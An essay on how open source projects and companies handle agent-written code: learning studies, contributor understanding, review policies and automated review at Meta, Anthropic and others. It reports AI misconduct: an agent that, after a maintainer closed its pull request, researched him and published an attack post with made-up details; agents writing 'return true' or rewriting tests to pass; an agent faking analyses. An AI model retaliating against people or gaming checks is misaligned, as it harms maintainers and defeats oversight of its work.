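Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment at Anthropic to test whether people learn less when an AI helps them write code. They recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All the developers had to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the solution, and the rest worked without one. Both groups then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

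The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The biggest difference was on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so these developers gave up some understanding for little or no gain in speed.

Scores varied widely with how participants used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, relied on it increasingly, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it generated averaged 65% or more. These subgroups were tiny, with as few as two people, and participants chose their own approach, so more capable or curious developers may simply have asked better questions. The experiment used a chat assistant, and someone who hands an entire task to an agent would probably learn even less.

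An earlier experiment with beginners was more encouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 people aged 10 to 17 and gave half of them a code generator. Those with the generator scored 1.8 times higher on writing code. They did no worse at modifying code by hand, and slightly but not significantly better on tests a week later. A plausible explanation is that learners had to modify code by hand after each writing task, which made them engage with whatever the generator had produced. Contributors could likewise make a small change to an agent's code by hand before submitting it.

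Borg and colleagues (2025) studied code maintenance in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. Other developers then extended that code without AI, and took about as long whether or not AI had been used to write it. This is some reassurance that AI-assisted code isn't inherently harder to take over, at least in a small application. It doesn't show how well the original developers understood the code they handed on.

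None of these experiments tested people who read an agent's complete diff before submitting it, which LLVM requires. Some anecdotal reports from workplaces suggest that the effect Shen and Tamkin found also occurs among professionals. ezyang, who coached junior programmers on using agents, found that agents demanded much more skill at reading code than their previous work had. A participant in the OCaml discussion described a company division that adopted AI code generation wholesale. The code passed its tests but had several serious security problems, and the developers no longer understood what they delivered. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) reports that more and more people say they don't know what is in their own codebases.

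### Do people understand the code they write by hand?

People submitted code they didn't understand long before they had agents. They copied fixes from forums, or changed a condition until the tests passed without knowing why that worked. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, even developers who had just written the code themselves lost a third of the marks. If maintainers accepted such work before, it may seem unfair to demand more of people who use AI.

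That is a good argument for applying the same standard to everyone, and some projects do. DebOps says in its policy that its standards "have always applied", and that it wrote them down because AI makes it so easy to produce plausible content without understanding it. In the Bitcoin Core debate, ajtowns pointed out that a rule about thoroughly understanding a change doesn't depend on whether AI was involved.

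The fact that people already submit copied code they don't understand is a weak argument for having no standard. Someone who copies ten lines from a forum may not understand them, but they had to find them and fit them into the rest of the program. An agent can write thousands of lines that the contributor understands no better. Writing code by trial and error also teaches people which attempts failed, which often explains why the final version looks as it does. When an agent makes the attempts, that knowledge stays in the session log unless the contributor looks for it.

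The comparison with handwritten code counts against the strictest proposals. If many competent contributors couldn't explain each line of their own handwritten patches, a project that requires this only of AI users is penalizing them for using AI. It should say so and defend the penalty on other grounds.

### Can the agent explain the code instead?

A contributor might reply that nobody needs to remember why a lock is there, because anyone can ask an agent. Models are good at explaining code, and agents are available at any hour.

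A contributor who only passes a maintainer's review questions to an agent is worse than no contributor, because the maintainer could have asked a model directly and had the answer in a minute. Maintainers ask the contributor because they want the judgment of someone who knows the change and can tell when the model is wrong. DebOps prohibits what it calls "LLM-mediated review", in which someone posts a model's reply to reviewers without "independent understanding or analysis".

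In the Julia case, Reymont asked the agent why it hadn't implemented the analyses properly only after the reviewer found that they were fake. The agent admitted the problem and listed in detail what each analysis should do. He concluded that an agent will be honest about its shortcuts if asked, but that "you have to remember to prompt it which I didn't at the very end". A few minutes of reading the code would have given him good reason to ask sooner.

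An agent's explanation of why code was written a certain way may also be a reconstruction. If a contributor asks in a new session why `get_session` takes a lock, the agent will probably infer the right reason from the code. But sometimes the lock serves no purpose, because the first agent copied it from a similar class that needed it, and the second agent gives a convincing reason anyway. Programmers also reconstruct reasons for old code, but the person who made a decision can sometimes remember why.

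The objection is stronger for a company that expects agents to maintain the code as well as write it. Osmani asks how the engineer on call will debug a failure at 2 a.m. if the original author can't explain why the code works. An agent might well find the fault before a tired engineer could reach the author by phone. Naur's evidence concerned people working from documentation, whereas an agent can reread much of a codebase for every task, which may be enough to rebuild a program's theory whenever somebody needs it. But the engineer still has to decide whether to deploy the agent's fix, which is hard without some independent idea of what the code should do. An open source project also can't assume its volunteers will have the same agents or want to use them.

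An agent's explanations are most valuable before the contributor submits the change. Shen and Tamkin's better-scoring participants used AI this way, and even Ghostty's rule seems to allow it, since it bars AI only when contributors explain the finished work. The careful reader could ask the agent what would go wrong without the lock, trace the two uploads through the code to check the answer, and then explain it to the reviewer unaided.

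### Why some projects keep AI away from beginners' tasks

Many projects label manageable tasks "good first issue" for newcomers. In December 2025, LLVM banned AI use on these tasks, an exception to its otherwise permissive AI policy. According to LLVM's *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (2025), contributors select these tasks to help newcomers get familiar with the code, so fixing them with AI makes no sense. The current policy adds that the tasks are generally not urgent and that automating them "squanders the learning opportunity". The ban also covers experienced contributors, who would use up a task that a beginner could have learned from.

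Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, also reserves some easy tasks for people. In February 2026 one of its maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, closed an AI agent's pull request because the project had intended the issue for human contributors. The maintainers leave such issues open, even though an agent could fix them in minutes, because they want another person to understand the code. Hanakai's *AI contribution policy*, which covers a family of Ruby projects, argues more broadly that maintainers should spend their limited time on valuable contributions and on helping people learn the project's tools.

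LLVM's reason applies most clearly to a newcomer who hands over the whole task, but its rule is broader and bars any use of AI tools to "fix" these issues. It isn't clear whether a newcomer may ask a model what a compiler pass does and then write the fix by hand. LLVM would do well to allow this explicitly, since people who used AI mainly to ask about concepts were among those who learned the most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A complete ban is simpler to state, but a beginner who is stuck with nobody to ask may give up, and the project would lose the future contributor the task was meant to attract.

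## Who must do the review and how projects check it

Who counts as the author determines whether the person who prompted an agent can also be the independent reviewer. LLVM always treats the contributor as the author. Review sites must also define the author, because their software controls whose approval allows a merge.

### Can the person who prompted the agent approve its work?

GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests they opened. If a contributor runs an agent on their own computer and submits the code from their own account, somebody else has to approve it. But Copilot's cloud agent opens pull requests under its own name, so the person who asked for the change could pass as an independent reviewer.

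According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, your approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count toward a repository's required approvals, so another reviewer has to approve it. Earlier wording from GitHub explicitly applied this rule to the person who had asked Copilot for the change. GitHub therefore treats the prompter as an author for the purpose of approval.

I think this is the right choice. Someone who prompts an agent can pass their own mistakes on to it. If the contributor with the memory leak wrongly believes that no other function frees the buffer, and puts this in the prompt, the agent's fix will look correct to them. A colleague might know that another function does free it. Because the prompter sees the code fresh, they may notice slips that an ordinary author would read past. That makes their self-review more valuable, but it doesn't correct a wrong idea of what the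 code should do.

GitHub wrote this rule for Copilot, so it may not cover another company's agent that opens pull requests from its own account.

Two changes in 2026 complicated matters. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval.

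Neither announcement addresses whether Copilot may approve a change that its own agent wrote. If this is allowed, a repository that requires one approval could count Copilot's approval of the change but not the approval of the person who prompted the agent. That would be strange, since the prompter might be the only person who had read the change.

### Agents that act on their own

LLVM bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example. BeeWare, a set of tools for writing Python apps, is more lenient. It lets an agent open a pull request or review code, but not carry on a conversation, because people who spend time reviewing code expect a person to respond.

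LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that repairs its Bazel build files. Bazel is one of several systems that can build LLVM. Most contributors don't have to keep it working, so their changes often break it, and developers at Google were fixing it by hand several times a day. *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot* proposed automating this work:

1. The bot notices that a change has broken the Bazel build.
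2. It tries a conventional program that adds missing dependencies.
3. If that fails, it asks an AI model for a fix and tests the fix by building LLVM, repeating this until the build works or it reaches a limit.
4. It opens a pull request, which a Bazel maintainer reviews and merges.

In a test on breakages from November and early December 2025, the AI fixed about 85%. More than 80% of its sample fixes were identical to the ones people had made, and some of the others contained harmless additions.

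The bot conflicted with LLVM's rule that contributors read AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it. One developer suggested that the bot prepare each fix and a person submit it. Supporters replied that copying the diff into a pull request by hand would add a step without adding any review. A participant in *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot* also argued that letting the bot open the pull request recorded more accurately who had done what.

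That is true, but under this arrangement the maintainer may be the only person who reads the agent's code. Normally a contributor reads it first.

Accepting this was reasonable for Bazel because the fixes are small, a build can test them, and they affect only a peripheral part of the project. The people who wanted the bot would also review its work, since a few people at Google had done over 85% of the reviews on the last 500 closed Bazel pull requests. The LLVM Project Council approved the bot, reasoning that a human was still in the loop and that the reviewers accepted responsibility for the submissions. It added that the decision set no precedent.

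### The Matplotlib pull request

The Bazel bot's owners are known and want to review its work. In February 2026, Matplotlib's maintainers had to deal with an agent that had no known owner and nobody who wanted to review its work. It called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Its pull request replaced some calls to one array function with a faster alternative.

Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for all new code, and that person has to demonstrate that they understand the change. Scott Shambaugh, who closed an AI agent's pull request to the project, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he considered the closure routine.

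In response, the agent researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post presented made-up details as fact. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending changes to other projects.

Shambaugh thought it likely that nobody had told the agent to write the post, though he later acknowledged that someone might have. At the time, nobody knew who was running the agent. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. If Matplotlib had merged the code, its maintainers would have had no identifiable person to ask about it or hold responsible.

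The agent argued in its post that maintainers should evaluate code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side. The code would have failed on its merits too, because the maintainers decided after more discussion that the speed improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code.

This doesn't justify the original decision, because Shambaugh didn't know it when he closed the pull request. One commenter pointed out that a human newcomer who took on the same task would also have wasted their time and been refused. Shambaugh's own justification is better. The project wanted a person who understood the change, and it had set the task aside to teach somebody.

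### AI as a reviewer

Projects that want a person to answer for each change must still decide how AI may be used to review it. AI could help a human reviewer privately, act as an extra check, or replace that reviewer.

An earlier draft of LLVM's policy allowed reviewers to use AI to help with their feedback, but not to automate the whole review or let AI decide whether to accept a contribution. This lets the reviewer discard the AI's bad comments before the contributor has to deal with them. But the reviewer may look only at the code the AI flags, as developers did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

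GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* recommends an AI review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for human review. Copilot reviews the change first, and the contributor fixes problems such as missing error handling before a person reviews it. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in this advice, but many people seem to follow it. By GitHub's count, more than one in five code reviews on the site now involve an agent.

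Joe proposed in *Adding AI review to GitHub as a fast first feedback layer* that Django, a Python framework for building websites, turn on Copilot's reviews to help its core team. Someone replied that OpenAI's Codex had recently impressed them by catching a subtle problem that people had missed, but that AI reviews mostly redescribed the change in unnecessary prose.

Django's *Submitting contributions* now forbids contributors from requesting automated AI reviews on its pull requests, because they don't replace human review and often distract maintainers. Contributors may still run them in their own fork, a personal copy of the project. The announcement, *(Disabled) Automated reviews in the Django repo*, says the rule is not a stance against AI-assisted work in general.

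Django's rule seems a good compromise. A contributor who runs the review in a fork still gets any useful warnings, and has to separate them from the unhelpful ones before a maintainer sees the change. However, the maintainers can't tell whether the contributor ran a review, and a newcomer may not know which of its comments to ignore.

Some tools can now take the second person's place for certain changes. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces documentation for "approval agents", which approve pull requests that meet a team's criteria and send the rest to human reviewers. The documentation says these agents do not replace a full code review. But if an agent's approval is enough to merge a change, that change may get no other review.

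The case for replacing a human reviewer with AI is strongest when the human would approve after a glance. An AI reviewer at least processes the diff, and it is available immediately. Administrators can also limit its approvals to low-risk files, such as documentation. Some companies go further and skip human review when tests or risk scores suggest that a change is safe.

Even a very accurate AI reviewer wouldn't provide everything the second person does. It can't take responsibility for the change, and it may lack context that a colleague remembers, such as an old outage or an unwritten rule. It may also make the same mistakes as the drafting agent. A colleague who reviews the change also learns something about the code, which otherwise only the contributor would know, and only if they had read it.

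### How can a maintainer check that someone read the change?

Maintainers can't watch contributors review their changes, and a ticked attestation box is weak evidence that they did. Maintainers have to infer this from how contributors behave and what they submit.

#### Questions about the change

Under the Loop project's AI policy, maintainers may ask specific questions if they suspect that someone used a tool to open a pull request automatically. They may close the pull request if the contributor doesn't respond or can't demonstrate understanding.

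Questions about design are a better test of whether a contributor understands the design than of whether they have read the diff. The expert who designed the upload client's retries could defend the whole design without having opened `session.py`. A better way to check whether the contributor read the diff is to ask, "Why does this change touch `session.py`?" Someone who had read the file would have an answer, or would at least have wondered about it.

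Contributors can paste either kind of question into a model and get a fluent answer within seconds, but someone who read the change carefully might give a short, awkward answer because they are nervous or don't write English well. A maintainer who judges answers by how polished they are will therefore pass people who haven't reviewed the change and turn away some who have.

#### A small revision

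GitHub's guide warns about agents that stop responding after a reviewer leaves detailed comments, or that reply without addressing them. It suggests checking the pull request for responses to earlier rounds of review. If a large change has no clear plan, the reviewer should ask the contributor to split it up or explain its parts before reviewing anything. The guide also recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code.

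Hora and colleagues describe a simpler check used by the testing framework Vitest. Its maintainers add the label "maybe automated" to pull requests that seem to have no human involvement, and close them after three days unless a person responds.

These requests are a good way to find abandoned pull requests, but an agent can make most small revisions in minutes without its owner reading the result. Three days is also a short time for a volunteer who is travelling or works on the project only at weekends. Someone wrongly suspected can easily respond to Vitest's label if they see it in time.

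A reviewer can learn more from how a contributor responds to a bad suggestion. A contributor who agrees to move the check in `get_session` outside the lock probably doesn't understand what the lock is for. But people also defer to maintainers out of politeness, and making bad suggestions on purpose would be a poor way to treat volunteers.

#### Signs of unreviewed text

Apache Flink, a system for processing data streams, lists signs that a contributor has not refined AI-generated work, including "walls of unreviewed prose", padded commit messages, scaffolding that does nothing, and tests that don't exercise the change. Flink closes such pull requests without review.

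Tests that check nothing and code that does nothing are faults regardless of who wrote them, so a maintainer can point to them without accusing anyone of using AI. Long-winded prose is much weaker evidence that a contributor skipped the review. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* accept AI help with writing comments, "especially in a non-native language", and LLVM's earlier draft encouraged people to use AI for translation. A careful contributor who uses AI in these ways may therefore sound the same as one who never looked at the diff.

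Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 contributors haven't read their change, and 60% of those submit prose that sounds AI-written. Of the 70 who have read it, 20% also sound AI-written because they used a model to translate or edit their description. A maintainer who suspects everyone whose prose sounds AI-written of not reading their change will be right about 18 people and wrong about 14, so 44% of the suspicions are wrong. If half of the 70 used AI for their descriptions, 35 of 53 suspicions (66%) would be wrong. The maintainer also misses 12 people who didn't read their change but whose prose sounds human.

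Some projects still act on suspicion. Maintainers of the JavaScript runtime Deno reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed AI use, and maintainers of the database DuckDB may hide comments they believe AI wrote. There appears to be no published estimate of how often maintainers get this wrong. These mistakes probably hurt non-native speakers most, since they have the most reason to use AI for their prose and may have the most trouble defending themselves without it.

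Wagtail, a content management system built on Django, instructs agents to add a note to the pull request that the code "has not yet been reviewed by a human". Wagtail's developers report that this seems to work with many popular agents. If the note is still there, the contributor either hasn't reviewed the code or hasn't read the description closely enough to correct it. The note is better evidence of a missing review than writing style is, but anyone can delete it without reading the code, and a careful person may forget to remove it.

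#### The contributor's record

A contributor's good record is weak evidence that they read the change they are submitting now, though a reviewer might reasonably worry less about someone who has answered questions well and fixed their own bugs for years. Experienced contributors may even be more tempted to skip the reading, because they have seen agents get similar work right and expect maintainers to trust them. A newcomer who has read the change carefully still has no record.

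All four checks work better as reasons to look further than as grounds for punishment. A specific problem, such as an unanswered question or a test that checks nothing, is a fairer reason to close a pull request than a claim that the contributor didn't read the code.

### What projects do about AI slop

Hora and colleagues recorded 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they collected, and sorted them into ten kinds:

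| Countermeasure | Times observed | Share of 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Bar autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or external contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
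| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Publicly denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% |

The percentages are shares of the countermeasures, not of projects. Even if all 91 mentions of closing pull requests came from different policies, they would cover less than a third of the 281. The survey counted the countermeasures written in the policies but did not count how often maintainers apply them.

Closing a pull request is popular because it takes seconds and the contributor can try again if the maintainer was wrong. A ban is harder to undo. Instructions for agents take almost no effort, but they work only if the agent reads and follows them. For example, the contribution rules of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, require fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets.

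More projects should limit how many pull requests a contributor can have open. Kilo Code, a coding agent project, asks contributors to have no more than three open at once. The rule doesn't require anyone to guess whether AI wrote the code, and it puts little burden on a careful newcomer, who is unlikely to need a fourth.

Projects are still working out their rules. Of the 92 dedicated policy files in the survey, 84 dated from 2026, yet 51% of the 92 had already changed. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files clearly explained why they were made. Of those 31, eight improved quality controls, seven dealt with disclosure, five made people more accountable, and only three restricted AI use further. NetBox removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents instead.

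Hora and colleagues warn that strict countermeasures may also put off legitimate contributors. They add that nobody yet knows whether a project can keep blocking newcomers without eventually harming itself.

### Ghostty's move from disclosure to vouching

Ghostty at first only required contributors to disclose their AI use. On 22 January 2026 its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, tightened the rules in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026). Outside contributors could now use AI only for issues the project had already accepted. Maintainers would immediately close other AI-generated pull requests and ban anyone who sent bad AI-generated work.

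Hashimoto estimated that agents had increased bad contributions at least tenfold. He said he was not against AI, which Ghostty's maintainers use daily, and apologised for the project's AI policy. The policy exempts maintainers on the grounds that they have proved they can use good judgment.

The exemption openly relies on the contributor's record. That is defensible because maintainers will have to maintain whatever they merge, but it means the rules don't establish whether a maintainer has read an agent's code. Hashimoto hopes eventually to require full transcripts of the AI sessions that correspond to the diff. These would help a reviewer see what the agent did, but wouldn't prove that the contributor had read the result.

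By May, Ghostty had also stopped trusting newcomers by default. A first-time contributor now has to open a discussion that briefly describes what they want to change and why, in their own voice and without having an AI write it. If a maintainer vouches for them, they can submit pull requests. Otherwise, the project automatically closes any they open. People who had contributed before the vouching system began also have to apply.

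This protects maintainers well, because reading a short request takes far less time than reviewing a thousand lines of code. It also lets them object to an idea before anyone builds it. But the request is weak evidence that the person will read what their agent writes. Once a maintainer has vouched for someone, that person can still submit a change they haven't read.

Ghostty's contribution guide also lets the project denounce people who repeatedly break the rules or submit poor work. The project adds them to a list and automatically closes their future interactions. The list is public so that other projects can block the same people. The AI policy is harsher, because the project can denounce someone for a single bad contribution that is clearly AI-generated.

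Mistakes do more harm when projects share these judgments. If one maintainer wrongly denounces someone, projects that have never dealt with that person may block them too. Vouches can also spread. rosslazer, in *Show HN*, described collecting projects' vouch lists into a reputation index that gives more weight to vouches from popular repositories. The next step was to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically. Established contributors would not have to apply to every project, but a maintainer's vouch based on one small fix might then be enough for a project where mistakes are much more serious.

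Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026) describes Ghostty's January policy as part of a reversal, after twenty years of open source contribution only getting easier. The policy burdens newcomers most. Someone who has found a one-line fix now has to write a request and wait for a maintainer before submitting it, which could easily take longer than the fix. People who rely on AI to write in English face a further obstacle, because they have to write the request in their own voice.

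Hashimoto does offer to help junior developers who put AI aside and make an effort. For a beginner who wants to learn, that help may be more valuable than unrestricted permission to contribute. It is less useful to an experienced programmer who has found one bug, doesn't want to join the project, and may decide that reporting the fix isn't worth the trouble.

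## When tests, proofs or risk levels replace reading every line

Ghostty protects its maintainers by limiting how much code reaches them. Several large companies instead let agents write far more code than before and reduce the share that people have to read. They rely on tests, automated reviews and gradual releases to catch mistakes.

### The argument that reading no longer scales

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the significant lines of code in each "human-landed diff" (a change that a person merged) rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. These figures suggest that each developer now produces about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1), although the two may not cover exactly the same changes. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed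 within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

Anthropic's volume has grown even faster. The post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that developers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day into the company's main repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that having a person read every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity", and recommends matching the review to the risk of each change. Wang and colleagues go further and call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy. They would rather ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it.

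That is a better question, since people miss many faults when they read. But the argument from volume shows only that reading everything takes a lot of time, not that the other checks are good enough. It also assumes that the extra code is worth having. *Beyond Code Generation* itself cites a finding that only 44% of agent-produced code survived into commits. DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, argues that teams caused much of the review burden themselves by neglecting old advice such as keeping changes small. In its own data, the median pull request grew by 64%.

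Many companies have changed how they review code before setting standards for it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote, but only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

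### What companies still have people review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has the most extreme rule. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says its AI team forbids people to write or review code. The team found that agents would write `return true` to pass a narrow test, and that they could rewrite any test stored with the code. So the team writes "scenarios" that describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. A model then judges how many of the runs would satisfy the user. This is a thoughtful way to stop agents from marking their own work, but McCarthy reports no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

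*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI had Codex write every line of an internal product in five months. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and agents review each change until all the agent reviewers approve it. The team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests containing about a million lines. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or around 2,300 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would have taken almost all of an eight-hour day.

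Lopopolo says the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", until it automated most of that work. Nobody there knows whether the design will stay coherent over several years, and Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment. The product was an internal beta with some outside testers, so a mistake would do less harm than in banking software or a compiler.

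The Claude Code team at Anthropic decides change by change:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's session.
2. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings block the merge.
3. A classifier decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvers.
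4. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the change first, behind a switch that turns it off quickly. The team then releases it gradually.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, adds from the same post that changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated checks keep a person in the loop, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without more reverts or incidents.

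From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but twice as many merges with a 40% lower revert rate would still mean 20% more reverts in total. The team was also improving its automated reviewer, so the figures don't isolate the effect of having people read less.

Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call", and its training material recommends requiring a human code owner to approve every pull request. The difference may be sensible rather than inconsistent, since many customers won't have the same release controls.

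Meta's RADAR system can merge a change without human review if the change passes every stage. RADAR excludes open source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. A risk model ranks each change by its chance of causing an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, but the limit is 50% for some AI-written changes whose source has a good record. An LLM also reads the change and must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If a conventional script rewrites code in a fixed way, Meta can approve the script once and then accept all its output.

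RADAR had merged 331,720 changes by the time of the paper. They were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Most of that gap could come from RADAR choosing easy changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about one-thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if both groups got the same review. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is better evidence for RADAR than the revert and incident rates, though it rests on the company's own judgment in hindsight.

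Google's account is much less detailed. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports the same figure but says human developers review the code. Approving or reviewing code does not necessarily mean reading every line.

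After a series of outages at Amazon, Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV later cited a Business Insider report that about 335 critical systems would need two reviews per change for 90 days.

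A rule based on how critical a system is, regardless of who or what wrote the code, would fit both the leaked documents and Amazon's denial. It would also work better than a rule for AI-assisted changes, because it wouldn't depend on engineers admitting they had used AI.

| Team or company | What a person must review | Who decides | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's AI team | Nothing | The team's charter | No failure rate |
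| OpenAI's Codex-written product | Nothing | Engineers may choose to review | About a tenth of the estimated time to write it by hand; no failure rate |
| Claude Code | Changes in the higher risk levels, and some fixed areas | A classifier and a fixed list | Reverted share down by more than 40% |
| Meta | Anything that RADAR excludes or rejects | Fixed exclusions, and risk limits set by each organisation | A third of the revert rate of other changes |
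| Google | All AI-generated code, at least enough to approve it | Company practice | No failure rate |
| Amazon | Disputed | Disputed | None for the disputed rule |

Reverts and incidents also measure only one purpose of review. DX cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and developers also used reviews to compare solutions and learn what their colleagues were building. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Adams and colleagues think the loss of shared knowledge is acceptable for RADAR's changes, but warn that it could become unacceptable as automation spreads.

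### What each kind of evidence establishes

A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result on the inputs tested, not what happens on other inputs or whether the expected result was right. In the upload client, the tests passed because the agent had turned off the certificate check.

A reproducer is a program or set of steps that triggers a bug on demand. If it fails before the fix and works afterwards, the bug was real and the fix removes it in that case. The Linux kernel documentation builds its procedure for AI-found bugs around this idea. In outline, the assistant must:

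1. Read the process documents, note the version of the code and locate the bug.
2. Try to write a reproducer for any bug that isn't trivial, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
3. Write a fix and check it, either with the reproducer or by repeating the complete analysis. If the fix doesn't work, try another.
4. Commit the working fix with a detailed message, but without a sign-off.
5. Identify the right maintainers, and list anything it could not do, such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix.
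6. Leave the result for a person to review and send.

The assistant has to try to write a reproducer but doesn't have to succeed, although maintainers may ignore a report without one. Repeating the analysis is a much weaker check than a reproducer, because the model may make the same mistake again. The documentation also recommends writing the fix in the session where the model found the bug, since its reasoning is still available there. This probably helps, but any misunderstanding of the bug will carry over into the fix.

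A reproducer can also miss bugs that a fix introduces elsewhere. In the network driver, it could confirm that the agent's fix stops a real leak without running another function that already frees the same buffer, where the fix would cause a crash. The kernel separately requires the submitter to review all AI-generated code, which gives them a chance to notice this.

Comparing the new version's results with those of an earlier version works well for changes that shouldn't alter behaviour, such as a tidy-up or a translation into another programming language. If both versions give identical results on 10,000 randomly chosen past requests, the true rate of differences is probably below 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). On a service with a million requests a day, that could still mean up to 300 different results daily. The limit doesn't apply to requests unlike those sampled,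 such as an attacker's, and the comparison won't reveal bugs carried over from the old version.

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Alive2 compares code before and after an LLVM optimisation and tries to prove that the new version never does anything the old one couldn't. For example, an optimisation might replace multiplying a 32-bit number by 8 with shifting its bits three places left. Testing a million numbers would cover about 0.02% of the inputs, while a proof covers all 4.3 billion. LLVM cites a pull request with an Alive2 proof as an example of a good contribution and calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness".

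But such a proof covers the before-and-after example, not the compiler code that decides when to apply the optimisation. That code might wrongly make the same replacement when the program multiplies by 9. It might also slow down every compilation to improve code that programmers rarely write. LLVM's policy makes no exception for contributors with a proof, who must still read and review everything an LLM generated.

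In a staged release, a company gives the change to a few users, watches for problems and then extends it to more. This tests the software under real conditions, but rare faults usually appear only after a lot of use. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring in the first 1,000 sessions and over a 99% chance of occurring in the first 50,000. The company must also be able to recognise the fault when it occurs.

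The upload client's disabled certificate check could get past all of these methods except a proof or test of that specific property. Ordinary uploads work, the old and new versions give the same results with legitimate servers, and a staged release produces no errors. A test that connects to a server with a false certificate is easy to write, but someone has to think of it first. A person reading the diff only has to ask why a change that adds retries also edits that line.

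### Are current models good enough?

Tests by paddo suggest that whether serious mistakes are rare enough for people to skip review depends on the model and the task. One argument for skipping it is that the best models have already reached that point.

paddo had models redo real changes from a production codebase, then graded the results with the original fixes' tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. There was also a change on which no model from any lab passed. This is a small, informal benchmark, and passing it wouldn't guarantee a merge, since maintainers also refuse working code that has a poor design or is hard to maintain.

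Agents may also cheat, as StrongDM's did when they wrote `return true` to pass a test. Even a low rate of cheating could matter at high volume. If agents cheated on 1% of 30,000 daily changes, there would be 300 cases a day.

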